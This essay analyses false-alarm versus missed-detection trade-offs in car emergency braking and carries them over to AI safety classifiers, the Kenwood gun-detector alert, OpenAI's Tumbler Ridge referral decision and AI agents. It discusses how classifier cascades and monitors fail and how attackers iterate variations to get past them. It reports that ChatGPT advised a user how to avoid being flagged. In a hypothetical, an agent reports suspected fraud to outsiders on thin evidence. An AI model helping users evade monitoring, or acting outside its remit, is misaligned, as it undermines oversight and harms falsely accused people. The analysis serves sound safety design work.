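When all the sensors are equally reliable, their weights are equal and the rule becomes ordinary k-out-of-n voting. If three sensors have the earlier illustrative values of p = 0.001 and q = 0.01, and danger is present in 1 decision in 10,000, two-out-of-three voting is best whenever a miss is between about 1 and 100,000 times as bad as a false intervention. That range is so wide that a designer with three good, independent sensors hardly needs to estimate how much worse a miss is.

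The rule needs values of p and q that suit the conditions. It also assumes that the sensors fail independently, so it too can give the wrong result when fog or ice affects several sensors at once.

### What a missed braking costs

Putting numbers on F and M for cars is harder than deriving the rule. NHTSA estimated that its 2024 AEB standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. These figures are forecasts, not measured results.

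AEB was common well before the standard. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that 20 manufacturers have kept a 2016 promise to fit it to at least 95 per cent of their light vehicles in the United States. To qualify, a system only had to cut the car's speed by 10 mph in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. The institute's summary of the conditions includes no limit on false braking. Many current systems do much better than the promise required and can typically detect pedestrians.

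### What false braking costs: the Honda investigation

The best public evidence on the harm from false braking comes from NHTSA's investigation of Honda's Collision Mitigation Braking System, its AEB system. When the agency opened the case in February 2022, it had 278 complaints, six of them alleging a crash, among an estimated 1.73 million Accords and CR-Vs (NHTSA, *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*, 2022).

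In April 2024, NHTSA upgraded its investigation of inadvertent automatic braking in Honda CR-Vs and Accords to an engineering analysis and extended it to later model years. By then it had received 1,294 complaints, of which 31 alleged a crash and 50 an injury. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024), which adds Honda's own records and removes duplicates, reports 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents. Quartz's *U.S. auto safety regulators expand probe into Honda Accord and CR-V vehicles* reports that the investigation covered almost 3 million vehicles. Daily Hornet's *93 Injuries Linked to Honda CR-V and Accord Phantom Braking* gives a combined total of 2,876 complaints, with no reported deaths.

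On these figures, about one car in 1,000 produced a complaint, and about one complaint in 60 involved a crash. None of the complaints in the Tesla phantom-braking case involved a crash, but that case concerned cruise control and similar features rather than emergency braking. The harm from a false intervention evidently depends on how hard the car brakes.

Injury incidents also outnumbered crashes by about two to one. If both counts are right, at least 46 of the injury incidents involved no reported crash, so hard braking probably hurt some people without any collision. An estimate of F that counted only rear-end crashes would leave out those injuries.

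Honda told NHTSA that some customers may not have understood the system and its limits. Many owners said dealers could not reproduce the braking or told them it was normal. Both accounts may be partly right. A driver who plans to steer around a slowing car may think correct braking is false, and a dealer's short test drive is unlikely to reproduce a rare fault.

A second case, on the Honda Insight and Passport, covers 295,125 vehicles. After removing duplicates, NHTSA lists 475 incidents, with three crashes and eight people injured. The complaint rate is higher than for the Accord and CR-V. The crash rate per vehicle is somewhat lower, but three crashes are too few for a reliable comparison.

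In April 2026, a jury cleared Honda in a class action over phantom braking in the Accord and CR-V (Miami Herald, *Honda Wins 8-Year Phantom Braking Lawsuit Covering CR-V and Accord*). Honda acknowledged that the system is not flawless but argued that imperfection is not a legal defect, according to Carscoops' *CR-V And Accord Owners Lose Eight-Year Phantom Braking Case Against Honda*. That argument is sound, since every threshold lets some errors through, but it does not settle whether Honda chose a good threshold.

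### A rough comparison of the two costs

The Honda cars in the main case had been on the road for about four years on average when NHTSA counted 93 injury incidents. That is about 23 a year among 3 million cars. At the same rate, the roughly 280 million light vehicles in the United States would have about 2,200 such incidents a year, about an eleventh of the 24,000 injuries NHTSA expects its standard to prevent.

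This comparison could be badly wrong in either direction. NHTSA investigated these models because owners complained about them, so they probably brake falsely more often than the average car. But many people never report an incident, as the Tesla case showed, and injury counts leave out the harm done when drivers who distrust AEB switch it off. The two figures also describe different systems, since Honda designed its cars' AEB years before the standard existed.

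Even a reliable comparison of the total harm that automatic emergency braking (AEB) prevents and causes would show only that AEB is worth having. Setting the threshold requires comparing the extra false stops that a slightly more sensitive system would cause with the extra crashes it would avoid. A system that prevents far more harm than it causes can still be too sensitive or not sensitive enough.

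### The same error in a heavy truck

False braking can do much more harm in a loaded truck. Land Line's *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates*, an opinion article in a truckers' magazine, describes a driver whose truck braked falsely on a snowy Michigan highway, jackknifed and nearly crashed into the median. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association has told regulators that its members fear an 80,000-pound truck stopping for no reason.

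NHTSA opened an investigation of certain Freightliner trucks in May 2023, after 18 complaints. Some of the trucks had come to a complete stop in a travel lane, according to Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected*. The case was still open in late 2026. Eighteen complaints and one driver's story cannot establish a rate, but they support a higher threshold for automatic braking in trucks than in cars. However, a truck that fails to brake also does more damage than a car.

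### How the US standard sets the balance

Congress ordered a rule on crash avoidance in 2021, and NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 in May 2024. It applies to new cars and light trucks of up to 10,000 pounds. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), the agency's response to industry petitions in the Federal Register, sets out the main requirements.

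| Requirement | Vehicle ahead | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds at which AEB must work | Above 6.2 and below 90.1 mph | Above 6.2 and below 45.3 mph |
| Result in track tests | No contact, at up to 62.2 mph | No contact, in daylight and darkness |

The standard also includes two false-activation tests. In one, the car drives over a steel trench plate, which US federal regulations (eCFR) define as a plate that road crews use to cover unsafe pavement. Metal reflects radar strongly, so the plate can look like an obstacle. In the other, the car passes between two stationary vehicles outside its path, as described in *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview* by 4activeSystems, which makes test equipment.

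NHTSA gave most of the weight to missed detections. A car has to avoid contact in many situations and at a range of speeds, but it has to refrain from braking in only two situations. This emphasis is reasonable if a miss is much worse than a false stop.

Automotive News' *New AEB rule will cause more phantom braking automakers say* (2024) lists Honda, Nissan, Stellantis, Volkswagen and the supplier Bosch among the companies that called the new automatic emergency braking (AEB) rule too strict. Their main trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, wrote that the requirements "will significantly impact incidents of false positives". The companies have a reason to exaggerate because they would bear the cost of compliance, but they also hold most of the data on how their systems behave.

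Their argument has a sound physical basis at high speed. A car braking at 0.9 g must start about 0.9 seconds before impact to stop in time from 60 km/h, and about 1.6 seconds before impact from 100 km/h. Moving 2 metres sideways at 0.5 g takes about 0.9 seconds at either speed. So at 100 km/h, the system has to brake about two-thirds of a second before a driver who plans to change lanes would need to start steering, and it may brake when the driver has the situation under control.

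A second sensor would not prevent this kind of false braking, because agreement between sensors reduces only sensor errors. The radar and the camera would both correctly detect a vehicle ahead, and the uncertainty is about what the driver will do next.

In November 2024 NHTSA granted parts of the petitions but left the standard largely unchanged. The Alliance's president, John Bozzella, called the decision "disastrous" and predicted that it would endlessly frustrate drivers. In January 2025 the group asked a federal appeals court to review the standard. The next month the Department of Transportation asked the court to pause the case while the department reviewed the rule, and the court agreed. The Alliance objects most to the no-contact requirement at 62 mph, which it considers unrealistic, according to The Spokesman-Review's *NHTSA delays new car rating updates for one year at industry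 request*.

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed giving the industry two more years to meet its automatic emergency braking mandate. The original dates stand until the agency has taken public comments for 60 days and issued a final rule, although its headline, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, implies that the change has already been made.

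| Manufacturers | Current deadline | Proposed deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Major automakers | 1 September 2029 | 1 September 2031 |
| Small-volume and final-stage manufacturers, and alterers | 1 September 2030 | 1 September 2032 |

NHTSA justified the delay by saying that the technology had not progressed as much as it expected. In preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The agency thus cited missed detections, although it also asked for data on false braking and the risks of unexpected stops. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes a statement from the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which called the delay unnecessary and said that it endangers everyone on the road.

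### What the false-activation tests leave out

The two tests can catch a system that always brakes for a steel plate or for cars parked beside its path, but they cannot measure how often a car brakes falsely in ordinary driving. A car that brakes for one plate in 20 will pass a single run 95 per cent of the time.

Drivers also report triggers that neither test includes. Truckers have described false braking caused by the shadow of an overpass and by guardrails on a curve, and shadows came up in the Tesla case too. A manufacturer could tune its software to ignore steel plates and parked cars without reducing false braking from these other triggers.

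Measuring how often a car brakes falsely takes much more driving than a track allows. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a car does so less than once in 100,000 miles, a manufacturer would have to drive about 300,000 miles without a false activation. A later software update could make the result obsolete. Customers' cars cover such distances quickly, so their records are the practical source of this evidence.

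### The data that would settle the balance

NHTSA asked Honda for much of what a designer would need to make this trade-off. Its *Information Request ID EA24002-01* (2024), sent in July when the agency had 1,397 reports, demands the system's required false positive rate and its receiver operating characteristic curve. That curve plots the share of real dangers the system detects against its false alarm rate at every possible setting, so it shows how many more dangers the system would miss with each reduction in false alarms.

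The golf-cart experiment by Akula and colleagues gives a small example of such a curve. Raising the camera's edge threshold from 2.5 to 8 per cent removed 56 false detections and added 28 misses, or two fewer false detections for each extra miss. At that rate, the stricter setting is better only if a miss is less than twice as bad as a false stop. But the sample had about as many real obstacles as false detections. If a car on the road had 100 false detections for every real obstacle, the stricter setting would prevent about 200 false stops for each extra miss, and it would be better as long as a miss was less than about 200 times as bad as a false stop.

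The curve shows the trade-off between the two errors, but not how much harm each one causes. For F, the letter asks Honda for the stored record of each braking event, including the speed before and after, how long the braking lasted and the peak deceleration the system commanded. With those records for a whole fleet, linked to crash and injury reports, an analyst could estimate how the risk of injury rises with the force and length of a false stop.

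Companies would have to count events the same way for such records to be comparable. The US standard already counts automatic braking as starting when the car slows at 0.15 g, which could serve as the common definition. Someone would also need video or other independent evidence of whether the road was clear, because the car's own log shows the software's interpretation, which could be wrong.

Missed detections are harder to count because they produce no automatic braking event to record. Crash records capture the worst of them. Software running silently in customers' cars could find others by flagging moments when the driver braked hard and AEB had not reacted.

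The most direct evidence would come from a manufacturer that randomly assigned cars to two settings of the same software and compared injuries per mile. Serious crashes are rare, so the groups would have to be very large, but several companies have millions of similar cars on the road. Sensors, drivers and routes would differ between the groups only by chance, so the difference in injuries would measure the combined harm from missed detections and false interventions.

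## What this means for AI actions triggered by one signal

Software can raise a false alarm about a person, much as a faulty vane can about an aircraft. A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, may label a message as a request for weapons advice or a camera image as a gun. Other software or people may then act on that label by blocking the reply or alerting the police. An AI agent, a program that uses tools such as email on someone's behalf, creates a different problem because it both interprets the signal and acts on it. It may read one document, conclude that someone has committed a crime, and report it.

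### Classifier cascades

Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, uses classifiers to stop its models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A single false alarm does little harm, since it only leaves a harmless question unanswered. But the classifiers check every exchange, so even a small error rate affects many people, and the cost of checking grows with traffic.

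The first published version of Constitutional Classifiers used two classifiers, one for the user's message and one for the model's reply, so an attacker had to get past both. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that this raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in a random sample of 5,000 conversations, and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent.

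Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe its successor. They had found that a message and a reply could each look harmless when the two together were not. Two separate verdicts could therefore both be wrong, although the evidence was there for a classifier that read the whole exchange. They built one that did, then cut its cost with a cascade, in which a cheap first check sends suspect cases to a stronger one:

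1. A probe, a simple formula applied to the protected model's internal calculations, scores every exchange while the model writes. It costs almost nothing because the model has already done those calculations.
2. If the score passes a threshold, a second classifier, built from a small Claude model, reads the exchange.
3. The system combines the two scores, giving the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45, and refuses if the total is too high.

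The last step resembles the weighted vote in the section on the costs of the two errors. The probe also averages its score over successive words, a kind of persistence check that keeps one odd word from stopping a reply.

In December 2025 Anthropic ran the cascade on real traffic in shadow mode, recording its verdicts without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the second classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05 per cent, so the second classifier cleared about 109 of every 110 exchanges the probe flagged. Some of the refusals may have been correct, so the false-alarm rate on harmless traffic was at most about one in 2,000.

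The company measured missed detections by paying people to attack each design. The table counts "high-risk" attacks, which got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| System | Computing cost (two classifiers = 100) | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
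| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly costs less to run, but its gain in detection is less certain. If it had been no better than the cascade of two classifiers, the attackers would still have found one weakness or none about half the time. If it had been no better than the oldest design, they would have done so about 12 per cent of the time. Expert attackers outside the paid programme also broke the cascade of two classifiers completely, using automated tools and considerable effort.

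A cascade that refuses only after both stages have run is close to a two-out-of-two rule, which should increase missed detections. Anthropic limits the increase by setting the first-stage probe's threshold very low, but an attack that scores below it never reaches the second classifier.

Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a cascade in which a probe decides clear cases itself, in either direction, and passes a case to a more expensive model only when its score falls within a band around the threshold. One confident score is therefore enough to trigger an action. Sending more cases to the second model lowered the error rate up to a point and then raised it, so checking every case worked less well than checking only the doubtful ones. However, the error bars overlapped for most settings, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain.

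### The Kenwood High School alert

A classifier's alarm can have more serious consequences than a blocked reply. On 20 October 2025, one such alarm at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, ended with police pointing guns at four students.

Baltimore County's public schools use Omnilert, a system that searches images from thousands of security cameras for guns. According to the district's *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025), trained safety staff review each alert and either validate it and call the police, or cancel it. Administrators and other staff also receive the alerts, but only for their information.

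A 16-year-old was holding a bag of Doritos while waiting for a ride home after football practice when, at 7:04 pm, an AI system mistook the bag for a gun and issued an alert. IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* reports that, according to a lawsuit the students filed in November 2026, the alert had a confidence rating of 90 per cent. Omnilert's staff looked at the image and forwarded it. By 7:06, the school system's head of safety, a safety manager and a police sergeant had reviewed it and cancelled the alert.

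The principal had received the same alert as a text message. She opened the link, watched the video and enlarged the image, but did not notice the cancellation. At 7:17 she reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours. The first officer arrived at 7:23. The lawsuit alleges that at least six police cars came, and that officers ordered the four students to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. The officers found no weapon.

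Maryland's inspector general for education found that 15 people had received the alert and that zooming in on a phone could cause a user to overlook the cancellation text, according to The Baltimore Banner. The inspector general attributed the alert to the position and angle of the student's hand, while the company attributed it to the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. The lawsuit claims that the principal overrode the cancellation, but school officials say she did not know about it. No court has ruled on the claim.

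The reviewers reached the right answer within two minutes, but this did not prevent the police response, because the raw alert had also gone to people outside the review, one of whom could start a response by another route. The officers were responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. The principal's report came from the same image that the reviewers had already rejected, so it added no independent evidence, although it sounded like a witness account.

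The confidence rating was also a poor guide to the danger. Fewer than 1 per cent of the thousands of alerts since 2023 had required a call to the police. If a typical alert has a 1 per cent chance of being real, sending armed officers without a review is justified only if a missed gun is at least 99 times worse than a false police response. A school might well accept that ratio, but a two-minute review lets it avoid most false responses with little delay.

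WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips* reports a claim by the students' lawyer that the county has 12 false alarms a day. Spread over the 7,000 to 9,500 cameras in the published counts, that is about one per camera every two years, so even cameras that are right nearly all the time can together produce a false alarm every two hours.

Omnilert defended its low threshold by saying that "missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome". But CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* reports that the system failed to detect a hidden gun before a deadly shooting at Antioch High School in January 2025. Lowering the threshold would not have helped, because a camera cannot detect a gun inside a bag or under clothing.

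The inspector general recommended that the county review how many people receive alerts and that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages. The county retrained administrators and police. Another Maryland district, Charles County, sends the alerts only to its security team, and its head of safety said it had had no false positives, according to a Banner article reposted by FOP Lodge 4, a police union branch. He may have meant no false police responses, since a gun detector with no false alerts would be remarkable. Limiting the recipients closes the route that failed at Kenwood, while training alone relies on people to remember not to use it.

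### The Tumbler Ridge account

In 2025, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reviewed an alarm about a user's account and decided not to call the police. On 10 February 2026, the account's 18-year-old owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school, and then herself.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether the account had broken the rules and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it, because the reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning". Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* relays a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees debated calling the police.

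The company explained its high threshold in CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026), saying that over-enforcement raises privacy concerns and can cause distress, for instance when police arrive at someone's home unannounced. The students at Kenwood probably felt similar distress.

After the ban, the user opened a second account. OpenAI's system for spotting returning offenders did not catch it, and the company found it only after the authorities had named her. Banning the first account had also cut off the source of the warning signs. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*, citing the magazine Mother Jones, reports that ChatGPT advised her on the second account how to avoid being flagged again. It also reports that she had used the first account to discuss an attack on a famous real shopping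 mall. If so, the reviewers had at least a named target, and their judgment that there was no credible planning looks harder to defend.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had loosened its referral criteria some months before the letter, to cover users who may be about to commit an attack even if they do not discuss its target, means and timing. Under the new criteria, it would refer the 2025 account to police. Global News asked when the change took effect, and its earlier questions about this had gone unanswered (*OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*). OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning offenders, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems.

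Looser criteria can catch many more people who are planning an attack. Suppose such a person mentions each of the three elements with a probability of 0.7, independently. A rule requiring all three would catch 34 per cent of these people, and a rule requiring any two would catch 78 per cent. The looser rule would also refer more people who are writing fiction or venting anger.

Whether the looser criteria are better depends on how many harmless accounts look like this one. If one flagged account in 1,000 belonged to a future attacker, and a police visit stopped half of those attacks, the police would make 2,000 visits for each attack prevented. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). Counting how many now qualify would give the number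 of extra referrals, but not how many of those people are dangerous.

A referral also lets the police compare the warning with what they already know. Officers had visited the attacker's family home several times over mental health concerns, so OpenAI and the police each held evidence that the other lacked. OpenAI set its threshold as if a referral were the final action, but it could have been the next stage of a cascade. A referral can serve that purpose only if the police check the report before acting on it, which the officers at Kenwood did not do.

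OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) now describes four stages: automated detection, human review, a deeper investigation of a small number of cases, and referral when there is an imminent and credible risk to others. British Columbia and the victims' families have sued OpenAI. In one of the US cases, a judge ordered the release of the chat logs on 8 December 2026, which may clarify what the reviewers knew.

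### When the AI takes the action itself

The Kenwood principal had one image, no knowledge of the review and a way to reach the police. An AI agent with access to a company's email could easily be in the same position. Suppose a firm asks an agent to tidy its files, and the agent finds a spreadsheet in which someone appears to have altered safety test results. This might be fraud, but it might also be a corrected mistake, a training exercise or a forgery planted to provoke the agent.

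If fraud is as rare as the danger in the two-alarm example, even a spreadsheet that is strong evidence of fraud will usually have an innocent explanation. An agent that emailed the regulator whenever it saw one would mostly accuse honest firms.

Braking on one sensor is justified because there is little time to check, but an AI agent that finds a suspicious spreadsheet usually has plenty. Any alteration has already happened, and another day of checking will rarely do much harm, so the agent should gather more evidence before it contacts anyone outside the firm. If a user writes that he has taken an overdose, however, a delay could kill him, and it is reasonable to alert someone on the basis of that one message.

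Rereading the spreadsheet or opening a second file by the same employee may add little evidence, because a forger could have written both files. Asking the user who assigned the task may clear up an innocent mistake, but the user may be the one who altered the results. The laboratory's original records would be a better check, because whoever edited the spreadsheet may not have been able to change them. If the agent cannot get those records, it can report its concern to someone the firm named in advance, such as a compliance officer.

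Many firms may also use copies of the same agent. If a model misreads a common type of spreadsheet as fraud in one firm out of 1,000, and 50,000 firms use it, it will make 50 false accusations. Regulators who received several of these reports might think they confirmed one another, even though they all came from the same mistake.

### Two models are often a weak vote

One remedy is to ask a second AI model before acting. How much this helps depends on whether the two models make different mistakes, and several studies have found that language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, often make the same ones.

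*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often shared mistakes in all three of its datasets, and that more accurate models shared more. The datasets covered 349, 71 and 20 models. In the two larger ones, the researchers measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. In the smallest, they compared the models' errors in rating résumés.

Two of Meta's Llama models, one apparently based on the other, gave the same wrong answer 97 per cent of the time when both were wrong. On a question with four options, models that chose wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. A model from Google and one from Writer, another company, matched 99.87 per cent of the time when both were wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

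The two models in that last pair were both wrong on about 22 per cent of all questions, and they agreed on almost all the rest. If their mistakes had been independent, both would have been wrong on only about 5 per cent. Buying models from two companies therefore does not guarantee independent answers, just as airlines that bought vanes from two makers could still have fitted the same plate around each one.

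Adding more models doesn't necessarily help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested a majority vote of 15 models on legal questions. The vote was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. If 15 models were each right 80 per cent of the time and made their errors independently, the majority would be wrong on fewer than one question in 200.

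At least one of the 15 models had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but no voting rule could identify which model was right. The same problem occurred on Lufthansa flight 1829, where the faulty sensors outvoted the one that worked.

Companies also use language models as judges that grade other models' output. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measured how similar such judges are to other models, comparing each pair on about 8,700 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. The models ranged from very small ones to some with 70 billion parameters. The study concludes that this similarity weakens oversight, since a judge is less likely to catch a mistake it would make itself.

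These studies mostly used exam questions, but a monitor usually makes a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to block a message. Two models that are both wrong about a yes-or-no question always give the same wrong answer. A designer therefore needs to know how often the second model is wrong when the first one is, which is the measurement the section on independence described for a car's radar and camera.

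Cunningham and colleagues came closer to this than the exam studies did. On about 7,000 exchanges from people attacking the system, the probe's scores matched an external classifier's less closely than two external classifiers' scores matched each other. Averaging the probe with one external classifier also stopped more attacks than averaging the two external classifiers. The researchers chose the weights on the same data they used for testing, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did nearly as well.

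The probe reads the protected model's internal calculations and the external classifiers read text, so comparing them is like checking a vane against inertial sensors. But the probe was trained on the same kind of data as the classifiers, with labels that another Anthropic classifier produced. If those labels are wrong about some type of request, the probe and the classifiers may both be wrong about it.

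### Unknown error rates, opponents and open-ended harm

AI signals are harder to manage than sensor readings, partly because a company may replace an AI model within months, while an aircraft manufacturer has records of millions of flight hours for a part that stays the same. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) offers a partial remedy for cascades, systems in which a cheap model answers first and stronger ones take over when needed. Its method runs the complete cascade on a set of test queries, measures the errors that each stage contributes, and deploys the cascade only if every stage passes. The results are little guide to how the cascade will handle queries unlike those in the test set.

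That limitation matters because people, unlike ice on a sensor, may deliberately look for ways to fool an AI system. If two independent monitors each miss 1 per cent of harmful messages, both should miss one in 10,000. An attacker who can try 10,000 variations can expect one to get through, and can then use it repeatedly. The joint miss rate for ordinary messages is therefore a poor guide to what an attacker can achieve. Limiting how often someone can try helps, which is one reason OpenAI's failure to notice a second account was serious.

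Attackers who hide their requests get worse answers from the model. In two tests by Cunningham and colleagues, techniques for hiding a request cut the model's score on a hard science exam from 74.2 per cent to 32.3 per cent in one and 49 per cent in the other. The difference suggests that a better technique might lower the score less.

Designers of physical systems can also limit the harm from a false alarm. Boeing restricted MCAS to one movement of at most 2.5 degrees, and false braking usually ends within seconds. Nobody can set such a limit on a report to the police. Once Kenwood's principal had passed on the image, neither she nor the software controlled how many officers came or whether they drew their guns. An agent can't recall an email to a journalist either. The harm F in the decision rule then has no clear upper bound, so an AI agent should require a higher probability of danger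 before acting.

### Different kinds of evidence before an irreversible step

These differences strengthen the case for cross-checks before actions that cannot be undone. Without knowing a signal's error rate, nobody can estimate how much protection a second signal of the same kind adds. A signal from a different source, such as a person who has seen the student or a laboratory's own records, is less likely to share the error, and an attacker would have to fake both signals.

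A second check should use a different source of evidence, not only a different reviewer. The three reviewers at Kenwood saw the same image as the software and still corrected its error, because they were better at recognising a bag of crisps. If the image really had resembled a gun, they could not have corrected the error, but a call to a coach standing nearby could have.

Reversible steps need less evidence. A company can pause an account for an hour after one alarm while a person reviews the case, much as a car can brake lightly while it waits for a second sensor. If the pause is long or the review never happens, the temporary step becomes a punishment based on one signal. OpenAI lets users appeal bans, which limits the harm from a wrong one.

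A cancellation also has to reach every person and system that could act on the alarm. Boeing and Airbus both made their software keep rejecting a suspect source until landing. Similarly, when a reviewer cancels an alert, a gun-detection system could withdraw the image from every phone and send the cancellation to the police dispatcher. The dispatcher would then have had the cancellation when the school's officer called at 7:17.
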